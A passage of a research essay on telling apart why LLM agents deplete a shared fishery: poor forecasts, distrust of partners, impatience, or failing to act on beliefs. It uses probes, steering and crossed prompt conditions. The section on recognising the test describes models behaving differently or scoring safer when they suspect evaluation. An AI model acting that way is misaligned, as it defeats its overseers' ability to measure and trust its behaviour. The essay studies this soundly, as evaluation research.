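The prompt may also have encouraged some of the apparent mistakes, though it would not explain a preference for the letter A. It told the models that players "may adapt their strategies", although these opponents never did. A model that believed this might give up points now to influence later rounds, which the calculation would count as an error.

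Sobotka and colleagues used steering to test whether the choices depended on the decoded beliefs. They used the probe's weights as the steering vector to push the model towards a different belief about its opponent, then compared its play with how it played when that belief was true. In the matrix games, steering brought the two closer together in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The result was about chance in The Chameleon and, with gpt-oss 20B, in the poker variant. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' play far more, but did not consistently earn them more points.

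The weak effect of steering has two possible explanations. The model may hold an accurate belief but make little use of it, or its choice may depend on a different estimate, stored in a form that the steering vector barely changes. Sobotka and colleagues accept that either is possible and count both as a failure to use accurate information.

The two explanations imply different faults when harm is delayed. Suppose a probe recovers a forecast of 80 tons from the refill fisher, but the fisher's choice depends on a separate estimate of 100. The fisher is then acting sensibly on a bad forecast, and its fault is weak foresight. If 80 tons is its only estimate and it overfishes anyway, despite being patient and trusting its partners, it is failing to act on what it believes.

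A model can also choose well when probes detect almost nothing relevant in its representations. In one version of the matrix games, the two types of opponent differed only in their payoffs, and probes could barely tell which type Llama faced. It still chose the best action against the true type 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it worked directly from the past moves and the payoff table, without identifying the type. A fishing agent might likewise respond to a falling fish stock without representing a date of collapse, so a failed probe is weak evidence of poor foresight.

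### Beliefs that form during reasoning

The models in the matrix games had to answer with a single letter. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* instead follows a model that reasons in writing, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, through 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. A lone defector earns 5, and its partner gets nothing. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the model was told only that there was a 70% chance of another round, and its prompt showed at most the last ten rounds.

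The opponents were five simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. Tit-for-tat copied the model's previous move, and grim cooperated until the model defected once, then defected for the rest of the game.

After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers cut off the text and asked the model which kind of opponent it faced and what move it would make. They read the probability of each answer from the model's final layer. This is still belief elicitation, but the answers come from the same reasoning that led to the actual move. The table shows how often the model identified its opponent, and the average probability it gave to the best move, before and after reasoning.

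| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model generally played better when its belief about its partner was correct, but the study judged play only by the model's own points. By that measure, the best move against a partner that always cooperates is to defect, which leaves the partner with nothing. An agent whose weight on others was above two-thirds would cooperate, and the study would count that as a mistake. A correct belief was not always necessary, since the model usually made the best move against the random opponent despite rarely recognising it.

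Tit-for-tat is the most relevant opponent because it punishes a defection one round later. If the two have been cooperating, the model gains 2 points by defecting and loses 3 in the next round, assuming it then cooperates again. The next round has a 70% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 2.1 points. Cooperating is better by only 0.1 of a point, and a model with a discount factor below about 0.95 would do better to defect. A model that recognises tit-for-tat and defects anyway may just be discounting future points slightly.

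If both players have been defecting, the model has to give up 1 point now to gain 3 in the next round. This is worthwhile at any discount factor above about 0.48, so continued defection is harder to blame on impatience. The study attributes many of these defections to a wrong belief. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for the program that always defects. The mistake is understandable because the visible record fits both programs after ten rounds of mutual defection.

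But in 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended with a wrong identification, it had named the right program earlier in its reasoning. A researcher who asked for its belief only once, early on, would have concluded that the model knew its opponent and chose badly.

The timing within each trace makes it less likely that the model picked a move first and then found a belief to justify it. The model's belief settled about 29% of the way through its reasoning when the opponent always defected, and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. Its choice of move typically settled at 98%. For all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse.

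The belief could still form before the move without causing it. A sentence such as "my opponent has cooperated every time" could change the model's answer about its opponent and separately make defection more likely. The model also tended to review its opponent before calculating payoffs, so its belief would usually settle first even if that belief did not affect the move.

The researchers also removed single sentences and measured how the model's predictions of the later text changed. Some sentences had a large effect, but removing a sentence removes everything in it, not only a belief. They did not alter the activations that carry the belief, leaving that for future work.

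They did look for ideas that the model never wrote down, using a method that estimates which words its activations are leading towards. In 74% of rounds, words such as "exploit" appeared in these estimates but not in the written reasoning. We can't tell from these words who is exploiting whom. They were most common against the random opponent and the one that always cooperates. They may reflect a risk of being exploited by the random opponent and a chance to exploit the cooperative one. The first would be a belief about the partner, while the second would mean giving the partner's interests little weight.

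### Time preference or a representation of time

Probes for time weight are also difficult because a model has to represent time before it can prefer one date to another. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for time preference in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the small model described above that answers without written reasoning.

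Researchers trained probes on pairs of options that differ in time scale without mentioning time, such as "firefighting and troubleshooting" versus "culture-building and capability development". The best probe, at layer 26, told short-term from long-term options with 99.2% accuracy, and it also worked on options that mentioned dates. But the researchers labeled the options as short-term or long-term themselves, rather than using the model's choices. A model that always chose the short-term option would also need to distinguish the two, so the probe does not measure patience.

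To find out which parts of the model affect its choices, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced one component's output with the output it had produced on another prompt. Each prompt offered a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later, such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. The most influential component was the attention step in layer 24, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Replacing its output moved the model's preference about 56% of the way to its preference under the other prompt.

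This is closer to value weighting, because the researchers measured a change in choice. However, both prompts stated a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, and only 10 pairs had no deadline in either prompt. The model had to pick the option with the greatest benefit within, for example, eight months. Only the six-month option pays out by then, so an agent should choose it whatever its discount factor. Patching could therefore have changed the choice by changing the deadline the model used.

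The same component also affected whether the model classified a goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, as short-term or long-term. That task doesn't involve choosing between options, so the component seems to handle information about time that the model could use in forming a preference but also uses in other tasks.

Steering produced a clearer change in behaviour. Rios-Sialer and colleagues built a steering vector from the probe and added it at layer 22, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. The model's advice on open questions also shifted from handling immediate problems towards strategy. Stronger steering made the text worse. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the probe worked best, so the layer where a probe reads a quantity most accurately may not be the best one for changing it.

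The researchers acknowledge that their vector may carry features that tend to accompany long-term thinking but aren't part of it. For example, culture-building sounds both slower and more ambitious than firefighting. Nguyen and colleagues met a similar problem when they steered agents towards long-term thinking and the agents left apples they could safely have picked.

A test with specific amounts and dates could show whether steering changes the discount factor. Suppose an agent with a monthly discount factor of 0.8 chooses between 10 tons of fish now and a guaranteed larger amount later. The table compares a steering vector that raises the factor to 0.9 with one that makes anything described as "later" an eighth more attractive.

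| Steering | Amount needed to wait 1 month | Amount needed to wait 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 tons | 38.1 tons |
| Discount factor rises to 0.9 | 11.1 tons | 18.8 tons |
| "Later" becomes an eighth more attractive | 11.1 tons | 33.9 tons |

The two vectors have the same effect at one month, so only the longer delay can distinguish a change in patience from a preference for the word. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured the change in odds rather than a discount factor, so their result is best described as control over how strongly the model favours long-term answers.

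They also found a clear case of information the model represented but did not use. Its activations ordered stated deadlines by length, from seconds to centuries. But when a deadline of one to five years ruled out the ten-year payment, the model still chose that payment about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Impatience can't explain this error, because the ten-year payment was the later one.

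### How an accurate probe can hide a false belief

Researchers usually train a probe to predict the truth, which makes it less suitable for finding out whether an agent is mistaken. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can recover, which suits their question about how much useful information the model has. To study why an agent neglects delayed harm, researchers need the estimate the agent acts on, including its errors.

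Suppose a fisher always foresees half of the coming loss. It represents a loss of 10 tons when the true loss is 20, and 20 when the true loss is 40. The best-fitting probe doubles the fisher's estimate and gets the right answer every time. A researcher would conclude that the fisher foresaw the whole loss and gave it little weight, when its only error was to underestimate the loss.

One remedy is to train the probe on forecasts that the model has accepted, whether or not they are true. The researcher could tell the model how much fish the lake will hold in six months, with a false figure in some prompts, and keep only the cases in which the model repeats and uses the figure it was given. The probe would then learn how the model represents the stock it expects. The researcher could then apply the probe to lakes where the model makes its own forecast.

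Outside researchers can do none of this when a developer keeps the weights private and its service does not return activations. They therefore cannot use these methods on the GPT, Gemini and Grok models that drained the energy reserve in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study. Sobotka and colleagues could test closed models only by asking them questions. GPT-5.4 mini mostly acted on its stated beliefs in two-action games, where following them more closely would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of cases. With three actions, the figure was 28.1%. Newer closed models may therefore act on their beliefs more reliably than the open models did, at least in very simple games.

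The games also differ greatly from a shared lake. The opponents in the matrix games ignore past moves, so no choice can cause later harm. Tit-for-tat and grim opponents in the prisoner's dilemma do retaliate, but this harms only the model, and the game has no stock that shrinks and regrows.

### Three readings from one choice

The missing experiment would read three things from an agent's representations just before it names a catch: its forecast of depletion, the catches it expects from its partners, and the weight it gives the future. It needs an open-weight model that overfishes at least sometimes, and four partners that are simple programs.

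In an ordinary fishery, partners who take more also deplete the lake faster, so a probe trained to detect one of these quantities might be detecting the other. The training set would therefore need lakes where partners take a lot but a hatchery replaces the fish, and lakes where partners take little but the fish hardly breed.

Time weight is the hardest quantity to train a probe for, because a simulator can supply the true stock and catches but not the agent's discount factor. The researcher could assign one in the prompt, for example by saying that a ton next month counts as 0.8 tons now, but the probe might then detect only the instruction. To check, the researcher would remove the instruction and see whether the probe's output still predicts which of two guaranteed incomes the agent prefers.

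Steering would then test each reading separately. For each quantity, the table lists the training labels and what, other than the catch, a clean steering vector should change and what it should leave alone.

| Quantity | Source of the training labels | Should change | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion within six months | Forecasts in the prompt, some of them false | The agent's answer about the lake | Its answer about this month's partner catches, and its choice between guaranteed incomes |
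| Partners' catches this month | Statements of the partners' plans, some of them false | The agent's answer about its partners | Its answer about what given catches do to the lake, and its choice between guaranteed incomes |
| Time weight | Discount factors assigned in the prompt | The agent's choice between guaranteed incomes | Its answers about the lake and its partners |

If the depletion vector also makes the agent choose the steadier income, the vector represents something besides a forecast. A random vector of the same size would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the catch.

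The researcher would also have to decide when to take the readings. If the agent has already written "80 tons" in its reasoning, a probe may only be detecting those words, so the raw-input comparison must include everything the agent has written up to that point. Readings taken before the agent starts writing would show whether the forecast was already represented in the model.

The refill fisher should take less when the researcher steers its forecast towards depletion. The distrustful fisher should take less when steering lowers the catches it expects from its partners, and the impatient fisher should take less when steering raises its time weight. An agent that foresees the collapse, expects restraint from its partners and is patient should take 10 tons without any steering. If it takes 20, and each vector changes its answers to the matching questions but not its catch, the fault probably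 lies in the step from forecast to action.

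## Combining the designs, and the confounds that remain

Without access to a model's weights, researchers have to rely on what an agent does and says. They can learn more from this evidence by combining several tests in one experiment, because an explanation then has to fit all the results at once. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, recommend this for studies of cooperation. They point out that each manipulation separates two mechanisms only under an assumption that may be false. Results that agree across manipulations with different assumptions are therefore more convincing.

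### One lake, eight conditions

The agent fishes the 100-ton lake with four simple programs, each taking a tenth of the fish every month. In the first month, the agent chooses between 10 and 20 tons. For the other eleven months, a program takes a tenth of the fish on the agent's behalf, so the agent doesn't have to guess how it will act later. The prompt says that the year has twelve months and that the partners are programs, which avoids hidden horizons and self-play. Each fisher starts with 50 tons of stored fish.

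The experimenter varies three things independently, which gives eight conditions.

| Factor | Standard version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The rules of the lake | Adds: "If the others take a tenth each month, taking 20 tons instead of 10 will lose you 22 tons. If they strip the lake, it will lose you at most 4." |
| Partners | "Four programs also fish here." | Adds: "Each takes a tenth of the fish every month." |
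| Timing of the harm | Smaller catches over the next eleven months | The same loss comes out of the fishers' stores tonight, and a hatchery refills the lake |

The forecast covers both kinds of partner, so it doesn't reveal which kind the agent has. Restraint yields 120 tons in total and overfishing yields 108, whether the harm is immediate or delayed. When the harm is immediate and there is no forecast, the agent still has to work out how large the loss will be. Conditions without an added text get neutral sentences of the same length, because any extra text can act as a hint.

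*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) crossed factors in a similar way, varying the settings of a local model in a balanced design with a group of simulated players for every combination.

In separate conversations, the experimenter repeats the two questions about next month's stock and each partner's catch, using the prompt without either added text. In another conversation, the experimenter offers the same two guaranteed incomes as before.

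The table shows what each kind of agent would do and say, assuming it believes what it reads and gives no weight to the others' catches.

| Agent | Takes 10 tons when the harm is delayed | Takes 10 tons when the harm is immediate | Its answer for the lake | Its answer for each partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refill fisher | Whenever it has the forecast | Whenever it has the forecast | 100 tons | 10 tons |
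| Distrustful fisher | Whenever it knows the partners' rule | Whenever it knows the partners' rule | 80 tons | 20 tons |
| Impatient fisher | Never | Always | 80 tons | 10 tons |
| Wrong about both the lake and its partners | Only with both texts | Only with both texts | 100 tons | 20 tons |
| Distrustful and impatient | Never | Whenever it knows the partners' rule | 80 tons | 20 tons |
| Forecasts correctly, but only when asked | Whenever it has the forecast | Whenever it has the forecast | 80 tons | 10 tons |
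| Knows better but takes 20 tons anyway | Never | Never | 80 tons | 10 tons |

The refill fisher and the agent that forecasts only when asked catch the same amount in all eight conditions and differ only in their answers about the lake. The impatient fisher and the fisher that knows better give the same answers, and their catches differ only when the harm is immediate.

An agent that never changes its catch may also be acting from a habit unrelated to the lake. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) calls nearly constant contributions across levels of risk a "default", and applies the word only to behaviour, not to the reasoning behind it. It also tests whether models choose dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. The fishery could include one, such as taking 20 tons and letting 5 of them rot. This is worse than taking 20 tons and wasting none,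 whatever the agent predicts and however little it trusts its partners or values the future, so an agent that chooses it isn't acting on the payoffs.

### An invented example

Suppose that a model produces these rates of overfishing when the harm is delayed. The numbers are invented.

| | Partners' rule not announced | Partners' rule announced |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 80% | 70% |
| Forecast | 60% | 20% |

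The amount of overfishing attributed to poor prediction depends on whether the experimenter adds the forecast before or after announcing the partners' rule. Adding the forecast first cuts overfishing from 80% to 60%, a drop of 20 percentage points. Adding it when the partners' rule is already in the prompt cuts overfishing from 70% to 20%, a drop of 50 points. Announcing the partners' rule cuts overfishing by 10 points if it comes first and by 40 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives 35 points for the forecast and 25 for the partners' rule, which add up to the full drop of 60.

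The averages depend on an arbitrary choice, so they don't measure each text's share of the blame. Alone, one text removes 20 points and the other removes 10. Together they remove 60, so 30 of those points appear only when the agent has both. Averaging gives each text half of those 30 points, which turns 20 into 35 and 10 into 25. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value and have good arguments for it as a fair way to divide money, but no further data could show that a different split was the true one.

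If neither text ever makes an agent overfish when it would otherwise have held back, the two texts together prevent overfishing in 60 of every 100 runs. The forecast alone prevents it in 20 and the partners' rule alone in 10, so at least 30 of those 60 runs need both. The agent that is wrong about both the lake and its partners behaves this way, because either mistake alone is enough to make it take 20 tons.

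Developers can still use the results without working out how much each cause contributes. If they can add only one text, the forecast helps more. If their agents already see one another's catches, adding a forecast should remove 50 points.

The separate answers help show why the texts worked. In 50 of every 100 runs, the agent overfishes when it knows the partners' rule but stops when it also has the forecast. If false beliefs about the lake are responsible, at least about half of the answers about next month's stock should be wrong. If nearly all of them are right, either the model could make the forecast but didn't use it when it fished, or the text worked as a hint.

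### The 20% that remains

The last 20% is not necessarily due to value weighting, even though the prompt now gives the agent the correct forecast and tells it what its partners will do. The agent may not believe these texts. Perrault and Wilder treat such information as an attempt to shift the model's beliefs, because a model may ignore it or draw some other conclusion from it. An agent may also believe both texts and fail to act on them, or take 20 tons because of the option's label.

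The immediate-harm condition tests this remainder. Suppose that overfishing with both texts falls from 20% to 5% when the loss comes out of the stores the same night. The amounts haven't changed, so 15 percentage points depend on the timing, as we would expect if the agent is impatient in some runs. Neither impatience nor indifference to others can explain the other 5%, because the agent itself gains 10 tons and loses 22 on the same day. In those runs, the agent probably disbelieves the forecast, fails to act on it, or doesn't care how many fish it has.

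If overfishing instead stays at 20%, impatience explains little or none of it. The experimenter should then check how often the agent chooses the rotting fish, and ask the agent in separate conversations what each text said and whether it thinks the text is true.

This comparison works best with both texts in the prompt, because a delay can otherwise also act through the agent's forecast and its distrust.

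Even with both texts, an immediate loss may be more vivid than a delayed one, or easier to compare with an immediate gain. The choices between guaranteed incomes help test this. If impatience explains the 15 points, the model should also choose 20 tons now and 8 later in about 15% to 20% of those conversations. If it always chooses the steady income, vividness or easier comparison is the more likely explanation.

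### An objective from the prompt

A clean result would show how much weight the agent gave the future during the experiment, but that weight may come from its instructions. Agents in both GovSim and the energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues received their objective in the prompt.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) shows how easily an experimenter can write a disposition into a model. It needed both cooperators and defectors to check that its simulated environments contained real social dilemmas. Both roles used GPT-6-Luna with the same scoring rule and identical prompts, except for one item that described the agent's role. The role texts included lines such as "What the other agents earn does not matter to you." A researcher who measured how much weight the defectors gave to others would mostly recover what the experimenter had written in that item.

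Perrault and Wilder likewise warn that current models don't have very stable dispositions towards cooperation, and that a different framing or suggested role can change their behaviour dramatically.

In the fishery, the experimenter can repeat the condition with delayed harm and both texts in three versions. One tells the model to earn as much as possible over the year, one tells it to earn as much as possible this month, and one states no objective. If overfishing is near zero under the yearly objective and near 100% under the monthly one, the model is following its instructions well. That is useful to a developer who controls the prompt, but it doesn't measure the model's own discount factor. The version with no objective comes closer to measuring it, although the word "fisher" already suggests a job and a reason to want fish.

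A related difficulty is that the agent may not want the fish at all. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that a number in a prompt is a stake only if it persists and limits what the agent can do later. Perrault and Wilder built an environment that meets this condition. In a sample prompt, the model has 9 credits, must pay 10 at the end of the round for the computing it uses, and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero.

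The fishery could deduct 5 tons a month from the agent's store and end the run when the store is empty. A second version would report the same balance but let the agent continue after it reaches zero. *Same Method, Different Task* proposes this kind of control because keeping track of a balance could change behaviour even if nothing depends on it. If only the first version reduces overfishing, the model is responding to the prospect of the run ending and not just to the task of tracking a balance.

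Perrault and Wilder also suggest training a model to pursue a fictitious currency, so that the experimenter knows what it values. They consider it an open question whether trained or prompted incentives are better evidence of behaviour in other settings.

### Recognising the test

A model may also show restraint because it treats the situation as a possible test. Evidence from 2026 on the size of this effect is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only a limited effect on benchmark behaviour when open-weight reasoning models wrote that they were being tested. Aranguri and Bloom found that such awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one safety benchmark.

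*Trilemma* (2026) is closer to the fishery, because its agents act for different people and can deceive one another. Agents that suspected they were being tested deceived no more or less often than the others, and in much the same ways. But the experimenters didn't choose which agents became suspicious, so other differences between the two groups could have hidden an effect of suspicion.

*Value Leakage* (2026) varied whether models were told they were being tested, in a task where their own values biased their answers about bets involving donations. The bias fell greatly when the prompt began with a note that it was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". The note strongly suggests that someone will judge the answer, so a model's own vague suspicion that it is being tested may have a smaller effect.

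These studies concern deception, donations and refusals. With a shared resource, recognising the setup could make a model take either less or more. It might fish less to make a good impression if it recognises a test of cooperation, or play the selfish textbook solution if it recognises a textbook game. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning.

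A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the diagnosis mainly if it differs between conditions. If suspicion lowers overfishing by 10 points in every condition, the differences between conditions stay the same. But a prompt that supplies a forecast and a complete rule for the partners looks more like an exam question than one that supplies neither. The forecast and the rule might then reduce overfishing by making the model suspicious, and the experimenter would mistakenly attribute the reduction to better information.

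Asking the agent whether it suspects a test is a poor way to find out. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) added such a question to its prompts and found that models treated the question as a sign of a test. An agent's silence about a test isn't good evidence that it doesn't suspect one, either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes models that, after training on documents about how evaluations work, scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

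It is better to have a separate model judge from the transcripts whether each one comes from a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used separate calls to GPT-5.2 for this. It also found that simulated deployments produced much less test awareness than traditional evaluations, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The experimenter could therefore rewrite the fishery as an ordinary work task, such as sharing a budget of computing credits, and check that the separate model rates all eight conditions as about equally likely to be tests.

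### Reasoning effort

As in the energy study, extra reasoning could change both an agent's forecasts and its values. Studies disagree about reasoning's overall effect on cooperation. *CoopEval* cites recent work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six games and found no such pattern on average. Telling models to reason step by step made no clear difference, while telling them to think about the other players' perspectives moved them slightly closer to the best result for the group.

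Running all eight conditions at both low and high reasoning effort would help separate these possibilities. If extra reasoning only improves forecasts about the lake, it should reduce overfishing where the forecast is missing and change nothing where both texts are present. The invented rates might fall from 80% to 50% with neither text and stay at 20% with both. The model's choice between guaranteed incomes should also stay the same.

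If overfishing with both texts falls from 20% to 5%, better forecasts are an unlikely explanation. The model may have become more patient, in which case it should also choose the steady income more often. Or it may have become better at acting on what it knows, in which case it should make fewer mistakes when the harm is immediate, where patience plays no part, and choose the rotting fish less often. More than one of these changes could happen at once, so the experimenter should report low and high effort separately.

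### From one decision to a long deployment

A deployed agent may work for days, use tools and build up a long record, whereas the fishing agent makes one choice from a short prompt. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall weakens agents' intention to cooperate, so an agent that fishes with restraint in its first month may not do so after a hundred months.

Kumar and colleagues tested directly whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour in longer tasks. After the six games, they put the same models into teams that analysed data with a Python tool and wrote scientific reports, all drawing on one pool of credits. They ran 17,388 of these simulations and scored each report for accuracy, quality and completeness.

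In a common-pool game, models that took more from the pool wrote less accurate reports, but their reports scored higher on quality. In a second version, where players could punish those who took too much, models that took more wrote more accurate and complete reports, but these scored lower on quality.

These figures are hard to interpret. Quality scores run from 0 to 1, and the fitted effect of being one standard deviation greedier than average was +0.65 for greed in one version of the game and −0.52 for greed in the other. Such large, opposite effects usually mean that the two measures overlap heavily. A model that takes a lot in one version probably does so in the other, so the analysis can't separate the two effects well. A model one standard deviation greedier in both would score only about 0.13 higher. Kumar and colleagues claim an association, not a cause.

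Their game also has no delayed harm, because whatever remains in the pool pays out at once and nothing regrows. The report scores don't measure whether a team overspent. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model that shows restraint on a lake would also show it with a shared budget.

However, the fishery protocol could be adapted to their team workflow. Four teams work in sequence, so any credits an early team wastes are unavailable to later teams. Kumar and colleagues already varied whether agents saw the whole budget, only their own team's spending, or neither. An experimenter could add a forecast of when the credits will run out, announce how much the other teams plan to spend, and charge a team for its waste either immediately or at the end. If the forecast helps in the fishery but not in this workflow, the diagnosis from the fishery is wrong for the workflow, even if it is right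 for the fishery.

### Runs, wordings and predictions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treat each run as one observation, because the four households share a reserve and each round affects the next. Their ten runs per condition contain 960 household decisions but only ten independent results. Each run would also count as one observation if language models replaced the fishery's programs. With programs as partners, one agent makes one choice per run, so large samples are practical.

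The table shows roughly how many runs each condition needs for an 80% chance of detecting each difference in the invented example at the 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Difference | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Partners' rule alone | 80% to 70% | 290 |
| Forecast alone | 80% to 60% | 80 |
| Extra effect of having both texts | 30 points | 70 |
| Immediate harm, with both texts | 20% to 5% | 70 |

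About 300 runs in each condition would be enough for all four, or 2,400 runs for each model. Detecting the extra effect of the two texts takes so few runs only because the effect is so large in the example. If it were half as large, detecting it would take about 270 runs per condition. The margin of error for that effect would be about 54 points either way with ten runs per condition, and about 31 with thirty.

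More runs of the same prompt don't help if the result depends on its wording. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the same strategic persona, written either as plain prose or as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only about 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. A wording that barely affects one model may therefore determine the result for another.

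The 300 runs should therefore use at least 20 wordings, with 15 runs each. The wordings should differ in format, in the order and labels of the options, and in setting, with some agents managing a pasture or a computing budget. If the forecast's effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points, 20 wordings leave a standard error of at least 3.4 points, however many runs each one gets. The experimenter should write these wordings before the main experiment and keep them out of the pilot runs, to avoid unknowingly choosing the ones that give the expected result.

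Researchers should also record their predictions in advance, because the eight conditions yield only eight percentages, and a mixture of the seven agents in the prediction table could fit many patterns after the fact. Ye and colleagues recommend registering both the changes a study will test and which results would count as the claim surviving them.

A stricter test is to estimate the mixture from the delayed-harm conditions and the separate answers, then predict the four immediate-harm rates before collecting them. In the invented example, if impatience explains the last 20%, the rate with both texts and immediate harm should be near zero. If a failure to act on the forecast explains it, the rate should be about 20%. A result of 5% would favour impatience for most of the remainder, and a result of 12% would mean neither explanation is enough on its own.
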